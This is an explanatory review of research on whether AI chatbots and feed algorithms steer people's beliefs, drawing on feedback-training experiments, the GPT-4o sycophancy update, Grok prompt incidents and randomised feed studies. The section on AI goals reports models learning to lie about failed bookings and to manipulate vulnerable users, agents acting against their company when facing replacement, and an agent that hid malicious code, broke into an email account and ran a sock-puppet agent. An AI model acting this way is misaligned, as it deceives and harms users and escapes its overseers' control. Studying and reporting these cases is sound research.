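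The comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed would separate the two by showing what the system would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on taste. An outsider cannot run it without the platform's data and training code. A platform could attempt a rough version using a model of its users like the one Carroll and colleagues built in 2022, but no platform seems to have published such a comparison.

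## Whether AI systems have goals of their own, and how owners' goals enter

A recommender system's objective is usually a formula that an engineer can look up. A language model is instead shaped by which answers its developer rewarded during training and by instructions a company wrote for it, and people have to test it to discover its tendencies. If a chatbot keeps nudging its users toward some opinion, the cause may be an owner's goal, a side effect of what the training rewarded, or a goal of the system's own.

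Suppose a chatbot regularly advises people to trust one particular newspaper. If the company wanted this, the advice should trace back to an instruction or a training guideline and change when the company changes its mind. If it is an unintended side effect of training, perhaps because raters liked answers that cited that newspaper, more of the same training should strengthen it and a different reward should weaken it. A goal of the system's own would have to appear across many situations, including some where pursuing it earned the system no approval or broke its instructions. For example, the chatbot would favour the newspaper when summarising email and drafting school essays, and it would look for ways around a request to stop. Breadth alone is weak evidence of such a goal, because a side effect of general training can also appear almost everywhere.

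### What training on approval teaches

User ratings, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, are free, unlike those of paid raters, and reflect what customers like, so they are tempting to use as a reward in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model would learn from them.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more answers like those the users had approved of and fewer like those they had disliked. They then repeated the process, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

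In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

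In the smoking case, a system gained by changing what a person decided to do, in only two turns of conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup was unrealistic, since real people who take up a bad habit do not reliably enjoy it and thank their adviser.

The researchers then made only some users easy to exploit. In simulated therapy conversations, a few users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a habit such as drug use, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when the exploitable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. This policy maximises total approval, because treating all users alike would lose the approval of one group or the other.

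A developer who checked average behaviour would probably miss this. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as before that training. The remedies the researchers tried did not help much. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. When another model removed bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings but talked people out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

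The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes wrote openly that it would deceive the user for that purpose. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches an answer, so it is poor evidence for or against intent.

These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two turns. The experiments showed that ordinary training can produce a short-sighted kind of manipulation.

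### The flattering update

A milder version reached the public five months later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

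ChatGPT's training combines several rewards with different weights, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings had probably made things worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The changes were released together, so OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but the added reward is the kind that Williams and colleagues had warned about.

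OpenAI's checks failed in a similar way. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. No test in the release process measured flattery. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and they all got the same default personality.

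Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". It is a natural way to talk, but a goal is more than the case requires. The model gave people answers of a kind that its training had rewarded. (The withdrawal doesn't help to decide the matter, because going back to the old model would have removed a goal as surely as a habit.)

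Flattery also steers people by pushing each of them further in the direction they already lean. A flattering system tells a user who suspects the neighbours and a user who adores them that they are both right, so an outside test for directional bias might find none.

### From high scores to goals

Some researchers expect the same kind of training to produce something worse than flattery. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men called the method a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score and does not teach it to help people. As models improve, they learn to game the scoring.

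Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter, and no one who objects can stop them. A week later, Christiano put the danger over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

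This forecast comes from someone who knows the training methods very well, but it concerns control of the world, a much larger matter than influence over opinion, and it does not show that today's chatbots have lasting goals. Bronson Schoen, who studies deceptive behaviour in models at Apollo Research, doubts that they do. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he said that current models mostly seek reward, or the approval of whatever is grading them. But he added that a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way during a test, since scoring well would serve that goal too. Developers also want to train models on much longer tasks, which would make the two kinds of model harder to tell apart.

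### Tests for consistent preferences

One way to look for goals is to ask a model to choose between outcomes, many thousands of times, and see whether the choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model saw two outcomes and had to answer A or B. The researchers then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

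P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

P is the probability that the model picks x, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. If two outcomes have equal averages, the model should pick each half the time. The model's choices are consistent if one set of values also predicts choices the researchers left out of the fitting.

Larger models made more consistent choices. The largest models' choices were circular, favoring x over y, y over z and z over x, less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

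The values of different models became more alike as the models grew larger, and this is the finding that matters most for collective thought. If competing companies' models share the same leanings, perhaps because they learned from largely the same text, switching between them does little to help a user avoid those leanings.

But a system can choose consistently without having a goal. Two criticisms published in June 2026 bear on this distinction.

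Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of values held across these tasks, but the finer rankings changed, and rates of exchange, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. At that rate, a model that traded ten lives for one when asked directly might trade four for one, or twenty-five for one, in a different piece of writing. A goal of the system's own should be more stable than that across tasks. The result also suggests that testing a model with direct questions reveals little about the slant of the articles it drafts.

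*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged the pieces without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for. Pieces written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since urging them to try hard produced a 76.8% win rate against the ordinary prompt.

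A person who cared about an outcome would probably put in some extra effort for it, so this counts against treating the rankings as motives. It is weaker evidence against steering, because a model could steer people by slanting its advice without writing better essays. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about charitable donations did follow their measured preferences, even though their performance on tasks mostly did not. Such a bias could influence many donors without the model pursuing a goal.

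Questionnaires, which many researchers used before these paired choices, have similar problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys that attribute a particular culture's values to language models, and found that they often lack basic checks on whether the results reflect the model or the design of the test.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

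Language models also choose between texts, such as when they decide which offer, application or article to pass on. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour text written by a model. They had five models write descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that already had descriptions written by people. The same five models then chose between the human and machine descriptions, seeing each pair in both orders.

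The models mostly picked the machine-written version, and did so more often than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of the data, gives the clearest figures. When GPT-4 had written the product description, the models chose it 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The result for scientific papers is less clear. Human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, 60% of the time, in a preliminary version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts than the scientists. Those judges were a small group of research assistants.

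This bias may not reflect loyalty to other AI systems. Żatuchin tested the narrowest form of such loyalty, whether each model favoured its own writing over that of the other four. The advantage was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of 5 points. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the experiment did not tell the models who had written each text, so the bias may have little to do with recognising an AI author. Żatuchin cites work suggesting that models give higher marks to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

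Hiring may be different. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an abstract describing a large experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or by other models. The bias against human writing ranged from 68% to 88%. It is still unclear why models prefer their own résumés but not their own product descriptions.

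None of this requires a goal, but it could still change which texts circulate. If software screens applications and sorts messages, people who let a model write theirs will get through more often, and others will learn to do the same. Kulveit, one of the researchers on the study, describes this drift in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where texts spread because they do well among machines. The drift favours a manner of writing, but no one has shown that it also favours particular opinions.

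### Behaviour that looks like intent

The most striking evidence for goals comes from models acting as agents, which carry out long tasks using email, files and other tools. In 2025 Anthropic ran simulations in which models from several developers handled email for a fictional company. When the company planned to replace the model or changed direction, models sometimes acted against the company, even when their instructions forbade it. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to achieve their goals. Anthropic reports that Claude models released from late 2025 on almost never behaved this way in the same scenarios. Some of these models' outputs also included remarks that the scenario seemed to be a test, so the better results may partly reflect recognition of the test.

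Christiano described a 2026 case that comes closer to steering. As Field reports it, the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge, and the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete it. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, in effect faking public support to change the maintainer's mind. The agent was trying to finish a task that people had assigned, so the case shows that a capable model may manipulate people as a means to an end, but leaves open whether any model has goals that nobody gave it.

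Events around GPT-4o in 2025 led some people to suspect that it had goals of its own. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August, users who had grown attached to it campaigned for its return, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Other users posted messages they had written with chatbots, often about an AI that had "woken up". Some posts included text that readers could paste into their own chatbots to bring out the same character. At first glance, a model appeared to be recruiting people to keep it running and spread copies of its personality.

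Selection explains most of this without any plan. Some people will grow fond of a model trained to please them, and they will object when the company retires it. Chatbots play an enormous number of characters, but outsiders see only the ones users post about, and users are more likely to post about a character that talks about spreading its message. Krueger and colleagues' programs learned to cooperate similarly, because the ones that happened to cooperate got copied. Better evidence of intent would be a model that brought up its own retirement with users who had shown no interest, and continued when they became annoyed. Yet the campaign did change a company's decision, so an AI system can gain human defenders even if it doesn't try to.

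### Instructions from the owner

Evidence about owners' goals is easier to find because owners usually have to write them down. Editing a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, can change its answers to every user overnight. The best-known examples involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X.

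In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had dictated a response on a political topic, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

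In June, Musk publicly objected to an answer Grok gave about political violence and said he was working on it. In early July, xAI changed Grok's instructions again, and Grok was soon praising Hitler. The company apologised and deleted posts. It traced the failure to instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The replies reflected both the owner's goal of a blunter chatbot and a side effect of the instruction to match tone, which made Grok echo the extremists who were writing to it.

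Grok 4, which came out the same week, sometimes searched for what Musk had said when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. According to xAI, the model had no opinion to give and reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If that is right, an owner's views can enter a model's answers without anyone writing them into its instructions.

These incidents are good evidence that whoever controls the prompt can push answers to one side for everyone at once. They are weaker evidence of what owners want, because xAI disowned the first two changes. People also noticed them because the results were so crude. If a company made its chatbot only slightly warmer about one party, users would be much less likely to notice, and detecting the change would take systematic measurement, such as the audit of X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok interpret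 other people's posts.

### Advertising

Most owners have a more ordinary reason to steer, which is to make money. Search engines and feeds have carried advertising for decades, and chatbots are starting to. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for users in the United States on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. A few weeks later, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no advertising.

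The obvious fear about advertising is that a chatbot will recommend whatever a sponsor sells. An outsider could test for this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. Anthropic gave a different reason for not carrying advertisements: even those kept separate from the answers give a company an incentive to keep people talking. OpenAI said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A company that did could keep its promise to separate advertisements from answers and still train its model on a reward much like the clicks that shaped social feeds. Comparing accounts would not reveal this, because they would all use the same model.

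### What the companies' rules say

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them or by leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It also asks Claude to be cautious about promoting its own views, because a system that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society. Goertzel makes nearly the same argument. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but the constitution does not let them turn it against the people using it.

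The rules make violations easier to identify but don't prevent them. The April 2025 update, for example, went against a section of the Model Spec that explicitly discourages flattery. The rules also constrain the model and the company's customers much more than the company itself, which can rewrite them at any time.

Side effects of training are the best-evidenced source of steering today. Researchers have deliberately produced them and observed them increase, and OpenAI has described one in a product used by hundreds of millions of people and named the reward that it thinks contributed. Owners' goals are second, because there are few cases and the owner disowned the most blatant instructions. But they are the better explanation when an AI pushes many people toward the same side, which a side effect like flattery does not do. There is much less evidence that AI systems have goals of their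 own. It consists of preferences that shift with the task and agents that deceived people while working on assignments or in contrived situations. If a company chose its training rewards in order to move opinion, it would combine an owner's aim with the reach of training, and the system prompt would show no evidence of it.

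## What feeds and suggested contacts do to beliefs

A feed can steer people's thinking only if what it shows changes what they believe. Comparing heavy users with light users cannot establish whether it does, because people with different views choose different things to read. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different feeds at random and later asking everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the feeds.

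Most of these experiments track affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political party than toward the other one. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). To compare results from different questions, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th, while a shift of 0.03 SD would move them to about the 51st.

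### The 2020 election studies

In the best-known experiments, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of American adults who had agreed to take part around the 2020 presidential election. Three of the experiments changed which posts people saw, or in what order, for three months from late September.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some participants a chronological feed. These participants spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of Facebook posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and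 posts from the other side also fell slightly. Yet affective polarisation, positions on issues, knowledge of the election and turnout did not differ significantly between these participants and those who kept the algorithmic feed.

The second experiment removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants then saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their opinions did not detectably change. They also knew less about the news, but it is unclear whether this would hold for Facebook users in general, because only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part and they may have been unusual.

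The third experiment tested the popular idea that social media polarises people by showing them mostly posts they agree with. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, the researchers ranked lower all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. People with an ordinary feed saw an average of 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, while people with the altered feed saw 92. More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources on the other side.

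Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance. They ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. Participants saw fewer like-minded posts but partly made up for this by being more likely to click on, react to or share the ones they did see.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. News and politics each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and Facebook was only one of many places where people encountered them. Opinions are hard to shift, perhaps especially in a bitter election. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced exposure to like-minded sources and never increased it. An increase might raise polarisation more than a reduction lowers it.

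*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, found that removing political advertisements also had no detectable effect on polarisation or candidate preference.

These results support only the conclusion that three months of a different feed did not noticeably change the political attitudes of adults, most of whom had used Facebook for years. Many people took them to mean that feeds do not affect politics. A commentary in Tech Policy Press pointed out that stable attitudes rarely respond to short-term product changes. It also called the chronological feed a poor baseline, because a feed of only friends' original posts would probably have performed very differently from one with everything from every page and group a person had joined.

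### Facebook's emergency changes

The ordinary Facebook feed, which served as the comparison in these experiments, changed while they were running. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes intended to limit false claims of voter fraud, partly by making untrustworthy news sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the paper on the chronological feed had not reported these changes.

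Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% starting on election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until early March. The experiment ended on 23 December, so the lower share covered 51 of its 91 days. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may explain much of this difference, and that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

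The ranked feed's share was 40.9% smaller, which means the chronological feed's share was 69% larger. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop, and only in the ranked feed, then without them the chronological feed's share would have been about 46% larger, which is still a substantial increase. This estimate is crude because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and an election may produce its own surge of misinformation.

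Guess and colleagues had already addressed this kind of objection in the original paper, where they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers could not learn from this that the ranking system had changed during the experiment. The dispute is also mostly about exposure. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, though they warn that other findings might not replicate. The attitude results came from a comparison with an unusually cautious version of Facebook, as did Nyhan and colleagues' results.

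The episode also shows how much outside researchers depend on the company. The public still doesn't know the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to assess the collaboration independently, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

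Guess and colleagues switched off the ranked feed for people who were used to it. A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, also switched a ranked feed on for people who were used to a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users in the summer of 2023 to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, for about seven weeks. X already let users choose between the two, so they did not need the company's cooperation. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

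Among those people, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The first group also gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change.

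Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. If it had undone the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have moved by about −0.12 SD, but it moved by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. A shortage of participants doesn't explain this, because the group was three times as large as the one whose algorithm was switched on.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithmic feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users start following those accounts. Posts from those accounts then appear in a chronological feed too. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still follows accounts they found through it. This could also explain why a chronological feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes on Facebook.

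There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves were older and better educated on average, and they used X more for news. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but these people might also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they read. Opinions might also take longer than seven weeks to shift back, whatever accounts a person follows.

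X's algorithm was biased towards conservative posts. Compared with the chronological feed, it made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. The conservative share of political content rose for Democrats as well as for everyone else, but opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents.

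The experiment doesn't show whether Elon Musk, who had bought the company less than a year earlier, or anyone else wanted this bias. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, under different owners. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. A system that selected posts only for popularity could have produced the same bias if conservative activists were better at getting reactions.

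### What people click and what they say they want

Ranking by clicks and replies would be less troubling if it gave people what they wanted. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm did this in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user rated both sets in random order, saying how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

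The algorithm's selection contained more emotional posts, and more hostility toward the other political side, than the chronological feed. After reading the political posts it selected, people said they felt worse about their opponents. They did not prefer these posts to the chronological ones, although the company's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. This is good evidence for the second of the six steps, since the system's objective and its users' stated wishes favored different political posts. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because people reported their feelings immediately after reading each post and may have felt differently an hour later.

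Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed would look like if it showed the posts each person said they valued most. It would contain less anger and partisan hostility, but it might still slant what people see by showing them more posts that agree with their existing views.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly changed how much hostile political content people saw. Their software used a language model to find posts on X that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic actions. For ten days, it moved these posts up for some of the 1,256 participants and down for others as their feeds loaded.

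People who saw less of this content rated the opposing party about two points warmer on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more rated it about two points cooler. Those who saw more also immediately reported more anger and sadness. The software reordered posts but did not delete any. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that participants "basically" could not notice the reordering.

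It is unclear how long an effect like this lasts or whether it would build up, but a larger experiment provides part of the answer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election, changing their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at the same time. One method promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged both parties would find valuable, and the fifth added news from a range of credible outlets.

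Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on the thermometer. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change is equivalent to undoing two and a half years of growth. Adding news and demoting outrage had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 SD. People became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own.

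This result is fragile because it only just passed the usual test for statistical significance and was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine, most of which did not change. The methods had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news, even when the software added news to the feed. However, all five methods pushed polarisation in the same direction. The software also worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the usual feed, which would have weakened the effect.

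An effect of 0.027 SD is also consistent with the 2020 results. Nyhan and colleagues called their results null, but the margins of error on most of their estimates were wide enough to include an effect of this size. The newer experiments suggest that changing a feed for a few months changes feelings about the parties very slightly if the change is aimed at hostile content, and by too little to detect if it is not. X's effect on opinions about particular issues was several times larger, perhaps because people hold such opinions less firmly than party loyalties.

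The two reordering experiments are also uncomfortably close to what Goertzel described. The researchers built an aim that participants had not chosen into a ranking system and moved their feelings toward it without open persuasion. The participants had consented to take part in a study, and most people would consider less hostility a good aim. A platform's owner could use the same method for a different purpose without needing anyone's consent. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions.

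Participants' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X, at least, might be able to run a less divisive feed without its users spending less time there.

### Video recommendations

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers to ever more extreme videos. The accusation combines the claim that YouTube keeps recommending videos similar to those a person has already watched (a filter bubble) with the claim that the videos become more extreme as the person keeps watching (a rabbit hole).

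Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both in four experiments with 8,883 people, using a site they built to look like YouTube. Three of the experiments tested filter bubbles, with videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered questions about their views and a week later watched a first video that the researchers assigned. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. In one version of the site, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and in the other, two did. After five videos, participants answered more questions.

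The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by assigning people to watch a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme videos also had little effect on attitudes.

Liu and colleagues call the slanted version dramatically more slanted than YouTube's own system, but it could make only a small difference to what people watched in a single session. Someone picking at random from the four recommendations each time would have watched, on average, only about half a video more from the starting side in the slanted version than in the balanced one. The assigned first video did affect people with moderate views, so the videos could persuade. The experiments are better evidence against sudden conversion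 than against slow change, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small number of vulnerable people.

Research on the real YouTube also gives little support to the stronger version of the accusation. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues used automated accounts to follow chains of recommendations and found that the videos became only slightly more extreme. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked people's web browsing and found that viewers often reached political videos through links on other sites. In another study, Haroon and colleagues nudged the recommendations of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, who then watched more balanced news, again without a detectable change in their attitudes. All of these studies either came after YouTube changed its system in 2019 in response to criticism or could not fully reconstruct what the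 earlier system did, so they are weaker evidence about the period that prompted the accusation.

### Suggested accounts, contacts and groups

Goertzel's list of what an AI would do in its first phase included suggesting mailing lists. The nearest equivalents today are suggested accounts to follow, people to connect with and groups to join. A post in a ranked feed soon drops out of sight, but following an account brings in new posts until the user unfollows it, so one successful suggestion can influence what a person reads for years.

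The X experiment provides the best evidence on this. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). The increase was clearest for conservative activists. The number of liberal accounts or news outlets people followed did not change significantly.

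Gauthier and colleagues then looked at what these people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, an increase of about 60%. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only some participants installed the software that recorded feeds. Before the experiment, the same comparison showed no difference.

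Heylighen had argued that an intelligent web would only give advice, which people could take or leave. These users were free to ignore the activists' posts, and most did not follow any new activists. But those who did still followed them after the algorithm stopped recommending posts. Going back to a chronological feed, as lawmakers and critics often suggest, would not have changed that. Users would have had to go through their list of accounts and remember why they had followed each one.

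LinkedIn, a professional networking site, ran a far larger experiment on suggested contacts from 2015 to 2019, randomly varying the algorithm behind its "People You May Know" feature for more than 20 million users. Some versions suggested more close contacts, who already shared many connections with the user, and others suggested more distant ones. Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues reported in Science in 2022 that moderately distant contacts helped people change jobs more than close ones did. A small change to the algorithm had affected who knew whom and, through that, where people worked. The researchers did not measure opinions, so it is unclear whether suggested contacts change beliefs in the same way.

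The most widely cited evidence on group recommendations is an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, which The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2020. It attributed 64% of joins to extremist groups to the company's own recommendation tools. The figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many of those people would have found the groups anyway, whether recommendations accounted for a similar share of joins to other groups, such as gardening groups, or whether members became more extreme after joining. Facebook could have answered all three questions with an experiment that withheld group suggestions from a random set of users.

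Facebook said in October 2020 that it had stopped recommending political groups in the United States. This was a month into the election experiments, which left people's existing groups in place. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people came to join those groups or how joining had affected them.

According to Iyer, a study from the same project, covering 208 million American Facebook users, found that political news from pages and groups reached more politically divided audiences than news from friends did. Politics seems to influence people's choice of groups more than their choice of friends. The data do not separate groups people looked for from groups Facebook suggested, so they can't show how much of the division the suggestions caused.

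### Effects over years

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, but many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. If a feed moved some attitude by 0.03 SD every six months and none of the change faded, the total after ten years would be 0.6 SD, a very large shift in public opinion. If half of the accumulated change faded in each six-month period, the total would never exceed 0.06 SD. A six-month experiment would give the same result in both cases.

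To look for signs of long-term effects, Nyhan and colleagues checked whether their results differed between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago, and found no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but it shows how people respond to a change in the feed now, not how earlier years on Facebook affected them. The X results suggest that the first weeks with an algorithm may matter most, and by 2020 few American adults on Facebook were new to it. Nyhan and colleagues recommend running longer experiments and studying new users. No published study appears to have randomly assigned new users to different feeds and followed them for years.

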